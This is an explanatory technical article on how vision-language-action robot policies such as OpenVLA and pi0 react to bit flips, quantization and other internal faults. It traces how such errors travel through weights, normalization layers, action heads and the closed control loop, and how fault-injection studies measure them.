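# How End-to-End Robot Control Policies Respond to Perturbation of Their Internal Layers

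## What an end-to-end robot policy is and what can disturb its inside

An end-to-end robot policy is a single neural network that turns camera images, and often a written instruction, into motor commands. In robotics, a policy is any rule that maps what a robot observes to what it does next. Engineers train the whole network together, with no hand-designed boundary between the part that processes the image and the part that moves the arm. The network computes with two kinds of numbers: weights, which are learned in training and stored in memory, and activations, which its layers compute afresh for each new image. Hardware faults can change these numbers, and so can attackers, engineers who compress the network to fit a smaller chip, and researchers who want to know how it works. Any such change between the network's input and its output is an internal perturbation. The robot may carry on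 as before, or it may fail at its task.

### Training vision and control together

Levine, Finn and colleagues (2015), in *End-to-End Training of Deep Visuomotor Policies*, trained an end-to-end policy network on a PR2, a two-armed research robot. The network is tiny by present standards, with seven layers and about 92,000 weights. Three convolutional layers slide small filters across the image and produce 32 maps, each showing where a particular visual feature appears. A fixed calculation reduces each map to one point in the image. A few small layers then take the coordinates of those points and the state of the arm, and output a torque for each of the arm's seven joints.

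To find out what joint training was worth, the researchers built two rivals. Both used vision layers trained beforehand to locate the target object and then held fixed. One rival handed its control layers the estimated position of the object, much as a conventional modular robot does. The other handed over the feature points that lay behind the estimate. These are the success rates at the target positions used in training:

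| Task (trials) | Trained jointly | Fixed vision, feature points | Fixed vision, estimated position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coat hanger on rack (18) | 100% | 88.9% | 55.6% |
| Block into shape-sorting cube (27) | 96.3% | 70.4% | 0% |
| Toy hammer under nail (45) | 91.1% | 62.2% | 8.9% |
| Cap onto bottle (27) | 88.9% | 55.6% | not reported |

The trial counts are small (on the cube, 26 successes against 19), and at new target positions the cube gap narrowed to 91.7% against 83.3%, but the versions rank in the same order on every task. Levine and colleagues attribute the modular version's failure to its position estimate, which was accurate to about a centimetre, while many of the tasks tolerate errors of only a few millimetres. Joint training also moved the feature points, placing more on the object and fewer on the background.

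"End-to-end" describes which weights the final round of training can change, so an end-to-end policy can include parts that were trained earlier. Here, the first-layer filters came from a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and the vision layers learned to locate objects before joint training began. The distinction still matters because nearly all of today's policies start from parts trained for another purpose.

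### From image to action in a present-day model

The usual design is now the vision-language-action (VLA) model, a robot policy built on a network, called the backbone, that has already learned from web data to answer questions about pictures. *OpenEAI-Platform* (2026), which describes an open robot arm and its software, reports that most backbones have 2 to 4 billion weights, with outliers at 500 million and 7 billion.

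*OpenVLA* (2024) introduced the model at the upper end. Its weights are public, and many later projects adopted it as their backbone, according to *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025). This helps explain why experiments on damaged networks use it so often.

OpenVLA divides a 224-by-224-pixel image into 256 patches. Two vision encoders, SigLIP and DINOv2, process every patch. SigLIP is good at identifying objects, and DINOv2 is good at locating them. The model joins their outputs, and a small network called the projector converts the result into the format that Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion weights, uses for words. Llama 2 then processes the converted patches and the words of the instruction as one sequence.

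Llama 2, like the other backbones here, is a stack of transformer blocks. Each position in the sequence carries a long vector of numbers, $h$, and in the usual arrangement each block updates it twice:

$$h \leftarrow h + \text{Attention}(N(h)), \qquad h \leftarrow h + \text{MLP}(N(h))$$

Attention brings in information from other positions, and the MLP, a small two- or three-layer network, transforms each position separately. $N$ is normalization, which rescales the vector to a standard size before the block processes it. The plus signs are residual connections, which make each block add to $h$ rather than replace it, so anything that enters $h$ at one block, including an error, passes to all later blocks.

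At the top of the stack an action head turns the result into movement. There are three common kinds.

OpenVLA represents actions as discrete tokens. An action has seven components (three for position, three for orientation, one for the gripper), and the model divides the range of each into 256 bins. These bins replace the 256 least-used entries in the language model's vocabulary, and the model generates an action as it would a sentence, one token at a time.

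A direct regression head outputs action values as numbers instead of choosing tokens from a vocabulary. In *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kim, Finn and Liang (2025) added one to OpenVLA and named the result OpenVLA-OFT. Training minimises the average absolute difference between the predicted and demonstrated actions. Each pass through the network outputs a chunk of several future actions (eight in their simulated tests).

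Flow matching is the method of *$\pi_0$* (2024). The head begins with pure random noise in the shape of a chunk of 50 actions and refines it. At each step the network computes a direction $\mathbf{v}$ that leads from the present noisy chunk $\mathbf{A}^{\tau}$ towards a sensible one, given the observation $\mathbf{o}$, and moves a tenth of the way:

$$\mathbf{A}^{\tau+0.1} = \mathbf{A}^{\tau} + 0.1\,\mathbf{v}(\mathbf{A}^{\tau}, \mathbf{o})$$

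Here $\tau$ runs from 0 (noise) to 1 (finished actions), so there are ten steps. The action expert, a separate set of about 300 million weights, computes these steps. It interacts with the backbone, a model of 3 billion weights called PaliGemma, only in the attention layers. The backbone processes the images once and stores its results, which the action expert reuses at each step.

The successor model in *$\pi_{0.5}$* (2025) combines two of these schemes. It first learns with discrete tokens, which speeds up training, and gains a flow-matching action expert in a second stage.

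The choice of head makes a modest difference in intact networks. Kim and colleagues compared several heads on the same OpenVLA base, with the same inputs and chunk length. In simulation, the average success rate was 95.3% with regression, 90.2% with discrete tokens, and 95.4% with diffusion, a close relative of flow matching that also refines noise. These results don't show how the heads compare when something inside the network goes wrong. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) groups the models it attacks by these three types of head.

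### Why nobody can simply check the middle

A modular robot produces intermediate results that a supervising program can check. If the vision module estimates that the bottle is 40 centimetres ahead, the program can compare that figure with a second camera, the previous frame or the dimensions of the table. The position estimate in the 2015 experiment could be checked in this way, but the version that used it never got the block into the cube.

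Joint training removes the loss of precision, but it also removes the point where intermediate values could be checked. In the $\pi_0$ backbone, each position in the sequence carries 2,048 numbers from block to block, and none of them has a unit, a name or a permitted range. OpenVLA's training objective scores only the predicted action tokens, so the values in between can be anything that leads to the right action, and there is no specification to check them against. An engineer can record what the values normally look like and flag departures, but those records describe only one trained network, and a harmful error may well stay within the normal pattern.

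$\pi_{0.5}$ is a partial exception. Before acting, it writes a short subtask such as "pick up the plate", then computes its actions using that text in place of the original command. A person could read the subtask and notice if it is wrong. But the camera images also reach the action expert directly, and the text doesn't specify where the plate is or how the hand should approach it.

The network also controls the motors almost directly. *$\pi_{0.5}$* describes a robot whose model sends target poses 50 times a second to simple controllers that track them, with no further trajectory planning or collision detection. An engineer could add speed and joint limits at that point, which would stop an impossible command but not a smooth reach to the wrong spot within those limits.

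### The vision layers take part in the decision

In *Feature Extractor or Decision Maker*, Wang, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) tested whether the network divides, without being designed to, into early layers that only describe the scene and later layers that choose what to do, and found that it does not. Damage to the early layers may therefore do more than degrade the network's description of the scene.

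They first compared jointly trained policies with policies whose vision encoder was trained on other data, mostly ImageNet photographs or first-person video, and kept frozen while the rest of the network learned the task. Across four manipulation tasks and four designs for the rest of the network, they report an average performance gap of 42% in favour of joint training. Their published averages give a gap of about 39 percentage points, or 45% in relative terms, so the 42% figure is best treated as approximate. Excluding one very weak encoder, VIP, reduces the gap to about 28 points, which is still large.

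The second experiment is more telling, because a gap like this could have many causes. The researchers picked pairs of tasks that show the camera the same things but call for different movements, such as reaching for a ball and picking the same ball up to drop it in a bucket. They trained a policy on the first task, froze its encoder and trained a new policy for the second task on top of it. If encoders only describe scenes, the swap should not hurt performance. On the real robot, pick-and-place success fell from 70% to 0% with a simple control part and from 100% to 0% with a stronger one, in 20 trials each. In simulated nut assembly, it fell from 35% to 5% and from 54% to 35%. The encoder had evidently kept only the information its own task needed.

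A revised version of *Feature Extractor or Decision Maker* (2024) reports that letting pretrained encoders keep learning during robot training raised their average success from 0.26 to 0.61, compared with 0.68 for joint training from the start. Most of the deficit therefore came from freezing the encoders rather than from pretraining them. The OpenVLA developers similarly found that fine-tuning their VLA model's vision encoder on robot data was crucial to good performance, although the usual advice for vision-language models is to freeze it.

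An error in the vision layers can affect which target the robot chooses as well as how clearly it sees the scene, because those layers already carry part of that choice. A designer who protects only the action head leaves that part exposed. These results don't show whether vision layers are more or less fragile than other layers, because Wang and colleagues injected no faults. They replaced one healthy encoder with another, which is a far bigger change than a few wrong bits. Their jointly trained encoders were also far smaller than a model with billions of weights, and in most cases learned from about 200 demonstrations per task. The 42% is the loss from using a frozen encoder and should not be read as an estimate of what a fault would do.

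### Disturbances inside and outside the network

Most research on the robustness of robot policies studies disturbances outside the network. In *On Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Model against Multi-Modal Perturbations*, for instance, Guo, Wu and colleagues test VLA models against 17 disturbances of the observations, instructions, environment and actions. In all 17, the network computes correctly, but it receives a bad image or instruction, or its command is altered on the way to the arm. An internal perturbation makes the network's computation wrong, even if its inputs are correct.

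Robustness to one kind of disturbance, external or internal, may not carry over to the other. Guo and colleagues found that models hardened against visual disturbances were no more robust to the other types they tested, even though all of these were external.

Internal perturbations have several causes. Radiation can flip a stored bit from 0 to 1 or back, and ageing makes circuits less reliable. Lowering the supply voltage saves energy but causes occasional memory errors. An attacker can also flip bits on purpose. In a Rowhammer attack, a program accesses one row of a memory chip so rapidly that cells in the neighbouring rows change. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* names integer weights as a target for such faults.

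Engineers also disturb networks deliberately when they quantize them, storing each number with fewer bits (commonly as 8-bit integers, or INT8), or remove whole blocks to save time. Researchers disturb networks to study them, using fault injection (introducing errors to measure their effect) and ablation (switching off neurons, features or layers to see what the policy can no longer do).

These origins call for different tests. Radiation strikes at random, so the average case matters, whereas an attacker looks for the worst case. Quantization changes nearly every weight slightly, and the engineer can try the result on the robot before anyone relies on it.

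The standard measure of random errors is the bit error rate (BER), the probability that any given bit is wrong. OpenVLA takes up about 15 gigabytes of memory at 16 bits per number, or about 120 billion bits. Even a BER of one in a billion would leave roughly 120 of them wrong.

### How long an error lasts

An error in a weight normally persists, so the robot uses the same wrong number for every image until somebody reloads the network. An error in an activation is normally transient, because the network recalculates activations for each new image.

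A defective multiplier in the processor can corrupt activations on every pass, so activation errors can be persistent too. Weight errors can be temporary, for example when a weight is corrupted during one read from memory but intact on the next.

Transient errors can also have lasting effects. Some networks carry a memory from one moment to the next, which can preserve an error. $\pi_0$ has no such memory, but it stores its processed images and reuses them in all ten refinement steps, so an error in the stored copy is present at every step. Because $\pi_0$ outputs actions in chunks, one bad calculation can also steer the arm for most of a second. *$\pi_0$* reports that the robot executes 16 actions over 0.8 seconds, or 25 over half a second on the faster arms, before the network processes a new image.

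### Closed loop, success rate and LIBERO

A robot policy works in a closed loop, where each action changes the scene and the next action depends on the changed scene. Unlike an image classifier's wrong label, a robot's wrong action can therefore affect what it does next. A robot with a fault may miss a cup, see in the next image that the cup is still on the table, and reach again. Or it may knock the cup over and end up in a situation that its training never covered, where further mistakes are more likely.

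Even without internal perturbation, policies differ in how well they recover from mistakes. In real-robot tests by Kim and colleagues, $\pi_0$ missed a green pepper and went back for it, while RDT-1B missed a bowl and went on pouring ingredients into empty space.

This is why studies of damaged policies need two measures. Open-loop deviation is the difference between the actions that the disturbed and undisturbed networks output for the same recorded images. It is exact and easy to compute, but it leaves out everything that happens once the arm moves. The success rate is the share of closed-loop trials in which the robot completes the task.

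Many of the success rates come from LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a Franka Panda arm. *LIBERO* (2023) introduced the tasks to study lifelong learning, meaning how well a robot carries old skills over to new tasks, but researchers now use them as a general benchmark. They mostly use four suites of ten tasks each. Spatial varies the layout, Object varies the objects to handle, Goal varies the goal, and Long contains tasks with several steps. Kim and colleagues ran 500 trials per suite. The original OpenVLA averaged 76.5% across the four suites. OpenVLA-OFT, which also received images from a wrist camera and readings of the arm's own position, averaged 97.1%, and $\pi_0$ averaged 94.2%.

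## How an internal error becomes a failed task

A wrong bit in memory changes a weight, which changes an activation. Later layers carry the change through their normal calculations to the action head, which sends the arm a wrong command. The result appears in the next camera image, which the network takes as input. The error can shrink or grow along the way.

As a hypothetical example with round numbers, suppose a network stores a weight of 0.005 in eight bits and one of those bits flips. The arithmetic is the same as in a real network.

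### From bit to weight

An INT8 network stores each weight as an eight-bit integer $q$ and computes with $w = qs$, where all the weights in a row share the scale $s$. In *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, the scale is the largest absolute weight in the row divided by 127. Seven of the bits in $q$ have values of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 64, and the sign bit has a value of −128.

With $s = 0.001$, the weight 0.005 is the integer 5, or 00000101 in binary. Flipping the sign bit gives 10000101, which is −128 + 5 = −123, so the weight moves from 0.005 to −0.123. Flipping the lowest bit gives 4, and the weight moves by only 0.001. In general, flipping bit $b$ (numbered 0 to 7) changes the weight by

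$$|\Delta w| = 2^{b} s.$$

The worst flip is 128 times as large as the mildest, and a random fault is equally likely to cause either. Even the worst flip is limited in size, though. The largest weight in this row is about 0.127, so −0.123 is a plausible value, and a check for impossible values would miss it.

Floating-point formats have no such ceiling. They store a number as a sign, a fraction and an exponent, and flipping an exponent bit multiplies the number instead of adding to it. Flipping the top exponent bit turns 0.005 into about 328 in float16, which has five exponent bits, and into about $1.7 \times 10^{36}$ in bfloat16, which has eight. In either format, the same flip turns a number between 1 and 2 into infinity or NaN ("not a number", the code for an undefined result), and a NaN spreads to nearly everything computed from it.

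*Bit-Flip Attacks* reports that in OpenVLA-OFT, flipping a single top exponent bit in bfloat16 changed the robot's action by 38% of its normal size, and ten or more random flips produced NaNs.

In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) flipped bits one at a time in language models' activations rather than their weights. Flipping the top exponent bit in Phi, a float16 model, reduced its accuracy on yes-or-no questions from 84.00% to 62.79%. Flipping any other bit left accuracy at 80.46% or higher. They rank quantized integers as the most resilient format, followed by float16, float32 and bfloat16, and attribute bfloat16's last place to its large exponent field. That can't be the whole explanation, because float32 has an exponent field of the same size. But bfloat16 has half as many bits in total, so a random flip is twice as likely to hit the top exponent bit.

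### From weight to activation

A layer computes each output as a weighted sum of its inputs, $y_i = \sum_j W_{ij} x_j$. If one weight changes by $\Delta w$, the output changes by exactly

$$\delta y_i = \Delta w \, x_j.$$

The sign-bit flip changed the weight by −0.128. If the input $x_j$ is 2, the output changes by −0.256. If the input is 0, the output doesn't change, so a damaged weight can be harmless for one image and harmful for the next.

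The effect on anything further along, such as one component of the action, depends on all the layers in between. The usual estimate is the first-order approximation

$$\delta L \approx \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}\,\Delta w,$$

where $L$ is the quantity of interest and the gradient $\partial L / \partial w$ is the rate at which $L$ changes as the weight changes. If $L$ is the arm's forward movement in millimetres and the gradient is 0.8, the flip should change the movement by −0.128 × 0.8, or about −0.1 mm. A single backward pass through the network gives the gradient for every weight. *Bit-Flip Attacks* multiplies each gradient by the exact change that each of the eight possible flips would cause, which gives a damage estimate for every bit without having to flip any of them.

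The approximation treats the network as linear around its healthy state, so it fails when the error is too large. Many layers contain a function such as $\max(0, y)$, which replaces negative values with zero. If $y$ is 0.1 and an error changes it by −0.256, the formula predicts that the output will also change by −0.256, but the output only falls from 0.1 to 0. An exponent flip that turns 0.005 into 328 is far too large for a linear approximation.

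The formula can also fail because the gradient is zero. Suppose $L$ is the squared distance between the damaged action and the healthy one. This distance is at its minimum when there is no damage, so its gradient there is zero and the formula predicts that no flip does any harm. A head that picks the highest-scoring token causes a similar problem, because small changes in the scores have no effect on the choice until it switches abruptly to another token. To rank bits on such a head, *Bit-Flip Attacks* replaces the choice with a weighted average of all the bins, then tests the flips on the real head.

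Finally, the formula adds up the effects of separate flips as if they didn't interact. When the same researchers flipped three bits in OpenVLA, recalculating the gradients after each, the average deviation of the action was 0.017 after the first flip, 0.090 after the second, and 0.153 after the third. The second flip added about four times as much as the first, even though the first was the best available according to the formula.

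### Through the layers

Suppose the damaged weight sits in the last layer of an MLP, so that the error of −0.256 goes straight into the vector $h$ that runs from block to block. Because of the residual connections, an error $\delta$ in $h$ becomes

$$\delta_{\text{next}} \approx (I + J)\,\delta.$$

The identity matrix $I$ passes the error on unchanged, and $J$ describes how the block's own contribution changes with the error. A block can reduce the error only by adding something that opposes it. If each of 32 blocks cancels 3% of the error it receives, 38% of the original error is left at the end. If each adds 3% instead, the error grows to 2.6 times its original size. In the invented case, $J$ is zero, so the error of −0.256 reaches the top of the stack unchanged.

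*Self-Healing Robust Neural Networks via Closed-Loop Control* (Chen, Li and Zhang, 2022) treats a residual network as a system that evolves in time, with each layer as one time step. An error in one layer is then a disturbance at that step, and its effect depends on whether the system's later evolution is stable.

Normalization complicates the picture. LayerNorm, one common version, computes

$$N(x)_i = \frac{x_i - m}{\sqrt{v + \varepsilon}},$$

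where $m$ is the mean of the vector, $v$ its variance and $\varepsilon$ a small constant that prevents division by zero. Learned scaling usually follows. *Numerical Fragility in Transformers* (2025) splits the calculation into centring, variance and scaling, and tracks the rounding error from each.

For a small error in a long vector, normalization roughly divides the error by the standard deviation. A standard deviation of 2 shrinks the error of −0.256 to −0.128, while one of 0.5 doubles it. *Numerical stability analysis of large language models* (2025) similarly bounds the error after normalization by a sensitivity factor times the incoming error, plus new rounding error and some squared terms. The squared terms are negligible for rounding errors, but a flipped high-order bit can make them the largest part of the bound.

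A large error, such as the first value in a vector of four numbers jumping from 1 to 9, is worse because it changes $m$ and $v$, which affect every value in the normalized vector. RMSNorm, the version used in Llama 2, divides by the root mean square without subtracting the mean.

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy vector (normalization leaves it unchanged) | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
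| Damaged vector | 9 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Damaged, after LayerNorm | 1.70 | −0.73 | −0.24 | −0.73 |
| Damaged, after RMSNorm | 1.96 | −0.22 | 0.22 | −0.22 |

The error moves the mean from 0 to 2 and the standard deviation from 1 to 4.12. LayerNorm therefore reduces the wrong value from 9 to 1.70, but it also changes the sign of the third value, which was correct. RMSNorm keeps the signs but shrinks the three correct values to less than a quarter of their size.

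Normalization therefore limits how large a single wrong value can get. Before the learned scaling, no output can exceed the square root of the vector's length, which is about 45 for the 2,048 numbers in the $\pi_0$ backbone. In the process, the correct values shrink towards zero. Each block normalizes a copy of $h$, while $h$ itself keeps the raw error, so the next block computes the same distorted statistics unless something cancels the error in between.

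*ReaLM* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in two language models, including Llama 2, which OpenVLA uses. The study flipped high-order bits in the results of matrix multiplications, one type of layer at a time. The last layer of attention and the last layer of the MLP, whose outputs go on to a normalization, were much more sensitive than the rest. Even without errors, vectors in these models contain a few very large values that dominate the normalization statistics, while most other values are near zero. A large error acts as another of these very large values. Errors in the other layers stayed local. The sensitive layers tolerated many small errors but not a few large ones. *CREATE* (Xie, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports the same kind of failure in a language-model planner for a Minecraft agent.

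Huang and colleagues also found that the last layer of the MLP was the most sensitive part of the final block, but they explain it differently. That layer maps a long vector to a shorter one, which they argue concentrates an error, whereas widening a vector spreads the error out. The layer also feeds a normalization, so its sensitivity fits either explanation. However, the last attention layer in Llama 2 was also sensitive even though it doesn't narrow anything, which favours normalization as the main cause.

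The two teams disagree about whether earlier or later blocks are more vulnerable. Huang and colleagues found that accuracy on science questions was between 81.26% and 82.21% when the fault was in one of Phi's first 29 blocks, and between 80.16% and 80.39% when it was in one of the last three. They conclude that later blocks partly correct earlier errors, and that the last few blocks have too little after them for this to happen. The gap is only one or two percentage points. In the ReaLM experiments, earlier blocks were slightly more vulnerable, but those experiments damaged every component of a block while the model processed its prompt, whereas Huang and colleagues flipped one bit while the model produced its first word. Neither result shows which depth is most vulnerable in a robot policy, which outputs movements.

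### Through the action head

A direct regression head multiplies the final features by one more set of weights, $a = W_o h + b_o$. An error in the features becomes

$$\delta a = W_o\,\delta h,$$

and no later calculation can reduce it. In the invented case, an error of −0.128 meets a weight of 0.8 and the command comes out about 0.1 mm short. The first-order formula gave the same answer because its gradient of 0.8 is the product of the factors along the way: 2 from the input, 0.5 from the normalization and 0.8 from the head.

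A discrete-token head compares the scores of 256 bins and picks the highest. If the top bin leads the second by 0.3, an error that narrows the gap by 0.2 doesn't change the command. An error that narrows it by 0.4 changes the command to the second bin, which may be one bin away or a hundred. In OpenVLA, the wrong token also becomes part of the input for later tokens.

In a flow-matching head, later refinement steps may undo part of an earlier error. In the simplest model, the head pulls the action back towards the right value with strength $\mu$, while a damaged weight pushes it away with constant strength $\eta$:

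$$\frac{dy}{d\tau} = -\mu y + \eta.$$

Here $y$ is the error in the action and $\tau$ runs from 0 to 1. An error $y_0$ in the starting noise shrinks to $e^{-\mu}y_0$. The damaged weight acts at every step and leaves an error of $\eta(1-e^{-\mu})/\mu$. A head can therefore reduce errors in its starting noise much more than it reduces the effect of a persistent fault. With $\mu = 1.5$, 22% of the starting error remains, but the damaged weight still has 52% of the effect it would have with no pull.

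*Bit-Flip Attacks* gives a more general version of the second formula, as an upper bound on how far a set of flips can move the action. To measure the first effect, the researchers shifted the starting noise in random directions and divided the resulting change in the action by the size of the shift. The ratio was 0.16 to 0.38 for $\pi_0$ and 0.04 to 0.22 for $\pi_{0.5}$, so both heads removed most of the disturbance.

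The researchers caution that these ratios don't show that the steady pull assumed by the bound exists, or predict how many bit errors a policy survives. $\pi_{0.5}$ withstood more flips than $\pi_0$ in closed loop, as its lower ratios might suggest, but by the first-order estimate each flip did more damage to its open-loop actions. With one type of attack, the deviation fell from 0.057 at five or fewer refinement steps to 0.025 at twenty, but under a stronger attack the robot never succeeded, regardless of the number of steps.

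*Let It Be Simple* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the same noise-to-action map amplifies a small change in the noise, using the direction that changes the action most rather than random directions. This amplification, the largest singular value of the map's derivative, was mostly below 1 for robot policies, so even in the most sensitive direction, a small change in the noise usually produces a smaller change in the action. For image generators, the value was 100 to 1,000 times higher.

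They attribute the difference to how much the inputs determine the output. A short text prompt fits many different pictures, whereas camera images, an instruction and the arm's position largely determine the next half-second of movement. The refinement steps matter less than one might expect. With one step instead of ten, $\pi_{0.5}$ scored 95.6% rather than 94.2% on LIBERO-Long, and $\pi_0$ scored 82.2% rather than 85.6%. Neither model's score fell on the other three suites.

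This suggests why the ratios are a poor guide to faults. The action depends only weakly on the noise because it depends strongly on the observation. A head whose output did not depend on the noise would have a ratio of zero, but it could still pass every error in the image features to the arm.

The shrinkage also fails near the points where the gripper opens or closes, where Chen and colleagues found that the stretch rises above 1. In cases they had selected for high sensitivity, shifting the starting noise by at most 0.1 moved the opening or closing by up to two steps of the action chunk. A gripper that closes two steps early may miss the object.

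### Around the feedback loop

The command is now wrong by 0.1 mm, which no camera would notice. What happens next depends on whether the error repeats and on what the robot does about it. Let $e_t$ be the distance between where the arm is at step $t$ and where it would have been with a healthy network. The simplest model of the loop is

$$e_{t+1} = a\,e_t + d.$$

Here $d$ is the new error that the damaged network adds at each step, and $a$ is the share of the old deviation that remains after the arm has moved and the policy has responded to what it sees. If $a$ is below 1, the robot corrects part of its deviation each time. If $a$ is above 1, being slightly off course leads it further off. Starting from zero, the deviation after $n$ steps is

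$$e_n = d\,\frac{1-a^n}{1-a} \qquad (a \neq 1).$$

Small differences in $a$ have large effects over 200 steps:

| $a$ | Deviation if $d$ recurs at every step | The same, with $d$ = 0.1 mm | Deviation if $d$ occurs at the first step only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 49$d$ | 4.9 mm | 0.018$d$ |
| 1.00 | 200$d$ | 20 mm | $d$ |
| 1.02 | 2,574$d$ | 257 mm | 51$d$ |

Suppose the task tolerates 5 mm of error. With a constant error, the robot stays just inside this limit at $a = 0.98$, however long it runs, but crosses it after about 35 steps at $a = 1.02$. An error at a single step disappears at $a = 0.98$ but grows to about 5 mm by the end of the run at $a = 1.02$.

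A wrong weight acts roughly like the constant error, and a brief activation error acts roughly like the single one. A damaged weight affects each image differently, and if $d$ changed sign at random, the errors would partly cancel. With $a = 1$, they would typically add up to about 14$d$ after 200 steps. Errors that always push the same way are more dangerous because they would add up to 200$d$.

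A stable arm doesn't guarantee that $a$ is below 1. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that a policy trained to copy an expert can make errors that grow exponentially with the length of the task, even if the system is stable both by itself and under the expert's control. Sufficiently varied demonstrations can prevent this. The result concerns imperfect learning in undamaged networks, but an error from a flipped bit passes through the same feedback loop.

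An internal fault can also change $a$ by weakening the policy's response to its own deviation, and open-loop tests may not detect this. Chen and colleagues tested a policy that received no reading of the arm's own position. Its errors on recorded demonstrations were 0.93 to 1.03 times those of the full policy, but in closed loop it succeeded on only 18.2% of LIBERO-Object attempts, compared with 99.6% for the full policy. The researchers then restarted the simulation from moments just before the grasp in the weaker policy's failed attempts. The full policy completed the task from 94.4% of these restarts, and the weaker policy from 5.6%. Most of these situations were therefore recoverable, but the weaker policy could rarely correct itself. The experiment did not involve an injected fault, but it shows that accuracy on recorded demonstrations is a poor guide to $a$.

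*Bit-Flip Attacks* offers a more direct, though not fully convincing, example of errors compounding into failure. Three flips ended all of OpenVLA's successes on LIBERO-Spatial, with an average open-loop deviation of 0.105 per step. *Bit-Flip Attacks* calls this deviation modest and attributes the failure to errors compounding over about 200 steps. But it also reports a normal action size of 0.169 for this policy, so the deviation was about 62% of a typical action, which could ruin a grasp without any compounding. The results for $\pi_0$ further weaken the link between per-step error and task failure. Three flips moved its actions by 57% of their normal size, yet it kept about half its successes after 30 flips.

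The linear model can't explain such differences because it leaves out physical limits, contact and grasping. Its deviation grows smoothly and without limit, whereas a real arm reaches the end of its range or hits the table. During contact, a small change in position can abruptly change the outcome. A peg 1 mm off centre may slide into its hole, while one 3 mm off may jam on the rim, where further pushing makes things worse. A grasp usually either holds or fails, and the gripper can fail while the arm moves almost perfectly. In one open-loop test in *Bit-Flip Attacks*, three bit flips reversed the gripper command on 99% of steps but changed the arm's motion by only about 0.003.

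The model also counts every departure from the healthy path as an error, although many paths lead to the same result. Xie and colleagues give this as one reason why the Minecraft agent's low-level controller tolerated errors well in the *CREATE* experiments. Several actions are often acceptable at a given step, and the controller runs so frequently that it can correct a bad choice at the next step. The effect of errors also depended on when they were injected. While the agent was wandering in search of a tree, they mostly altered its route. Once it had started chopping, which takes a series of accurate blows to the same block, similar errors could stop it from finishing.

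## How sensitivity is measured

Researchers measure sensitivity by fault injection, and the result depends heavily on the error injected. In *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, three selected bit flips reduced OpenVLA's success rate on LIBERO-Spatial to zero, but with 300 random flips it still averaged 90% over five random sets, compared with 88% without any flips. A claim that a policy is robust therefore means little without a description of the test.

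### The choices in a fault-injection study

| Choice | Common options | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Stored weights, activations, results of arithmetic | Does the danger come from the memory or the processor? |
| Error | Random bit flip, stuck value, Gaussian noise, zero | Which physical fault or engineering change does the test represent? |
| Place | One layer, one type of layer, the whole network | Which part needs protection? |
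| Moment | A random step, or a stage such as the grasp | When can the robot least afford an error? |
| Duration | One calculation, several steps, the whole run | Does the robot recover once the error stops? |
| Rate | A number of errors, or a bit error rate | How much damage can the policy tolerate? |

A random bit flip imitates the effect of radiation or a memory fault. A stuck value imitates a broken circuit that gives the same output whatever its input. Gaussian noise adds a random amount, usually small, to every number. It resembles few digital faults, but the experimenter can adjust its strength smoothly. Zeroing a component is a form of ablation.

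At the same bit error rate, a layer with ten times as many weights receives ten times as many errors. Researchers can apply the same rate to every layer to find which is likely to cause the most failures on real hardware, or the same number of errors to find which layer is most sensitive to each error. The two tests can rank layers differently.

In *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), Jha, Banerjee and colleagues found that a fault's effect depended heavily on when it occurred and how long it lasted. They built DriveFI, a fault injector for self-driving software, and tested it in simulation on NVIDIA's DriveAV and Baidu's Apollo, two modular systems with separate programs for perception, planning and control. When DriveFI held Apollo's throttle command at maximum for 30 consecutive camera frames, starting at frame 400, the car didn't have enough time to stop. In a different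 scenario, DriveAV braked and recovered from a throttle error of the same length.

### From circuits to software

Researchers can simulate the same physical fault at several levels. A gate-level simulator reproduces the individual logic gates of a chip. A micro-architecture simulator models its registers and larger components. An instruction-level injector changes the result of one instruction while a program runs on a real processor. At the highest level, a few lines of software alter a tensor, which is an array of weights or activations. Experiments at higher levels run faster but leave out more of the hardware.

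In *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026) injected faults at the instruction level in language models of up to 3.2 billion weights. Flips in low-order bits silently corrupted the output in fewer than 1% of injections, but crashed or hung the program in about 17%. Illegal memory accesses, which can occur when a flip changes the address where the program looks for its data, caused more than 90% of all crashes and hangs. Tensor-level injection does not change addresses, so it would miss nearly all of these failures. If the program crashes on a robot, new commands stop arriving, and the arm's next movement depends on its low-level controller.

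The extra detail takes a lot of computing time. In one part of the study, 24,000 injections per model took about 800 hours on a data-centre GPU, even with single text samples instead of full test sets. One robot trial can need dozens or hundreds of passes through a larger network, which makes tensor-level injection appealing for policies.

It's less clear that the errors injected this way resemble real ones. Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, simulated a data-centre GPU gate by gate, using more than three million simulator-hours. They held one point in the circuit at 0 or 1, ran one of 63 small test programs, and compared the output with that of a fault-free run. Silent data corruption is a wrong result that the hardware doesn't flag. Across about 600 million corrupted values, they found:

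| Corrupted value | Share |
|---|---|
| All bits zero | 50.68% |
| Wrong but valid number | 48.31% |
| Infinity or NaN | 1.01% |

Single-bit flips made up less than 40% of the bit-flip corruptions, compared with 72% to 98% in the reports on ordinary processors (CPUs) that Tung and colleagues cite. The errors also came in regular patterns. A GPU runs threads in groups, here of 32, and a fault in a shared circuit often corrupted every second, fourth, eighth or sixteenth output.

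The usual software test instead flips each bit independently with a fixed probability. *CREATE* (Xie et al.) uses this error model and describes it as widely used. At a bit error rate of one in a million, almost every corrupted number has exactly one wrong bit, and the corrupted numbers are scattered at random. Such a test almost never produces a zeroed block of activations or a regular stripe of errors, so it could miss a policy's weakness to either.

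The gate-level results can't replace other results in every case, because they concern permanent defects, whereas a particle strike is brief, and because the test programs performed single operations such as additions and matrix multiplications. The large share of zeros is partly due to the test setup, in which a fault that cancelled a calculation left the output memory at its initial value of zero. In a running policy, that memory might hold numbers from the previous image.

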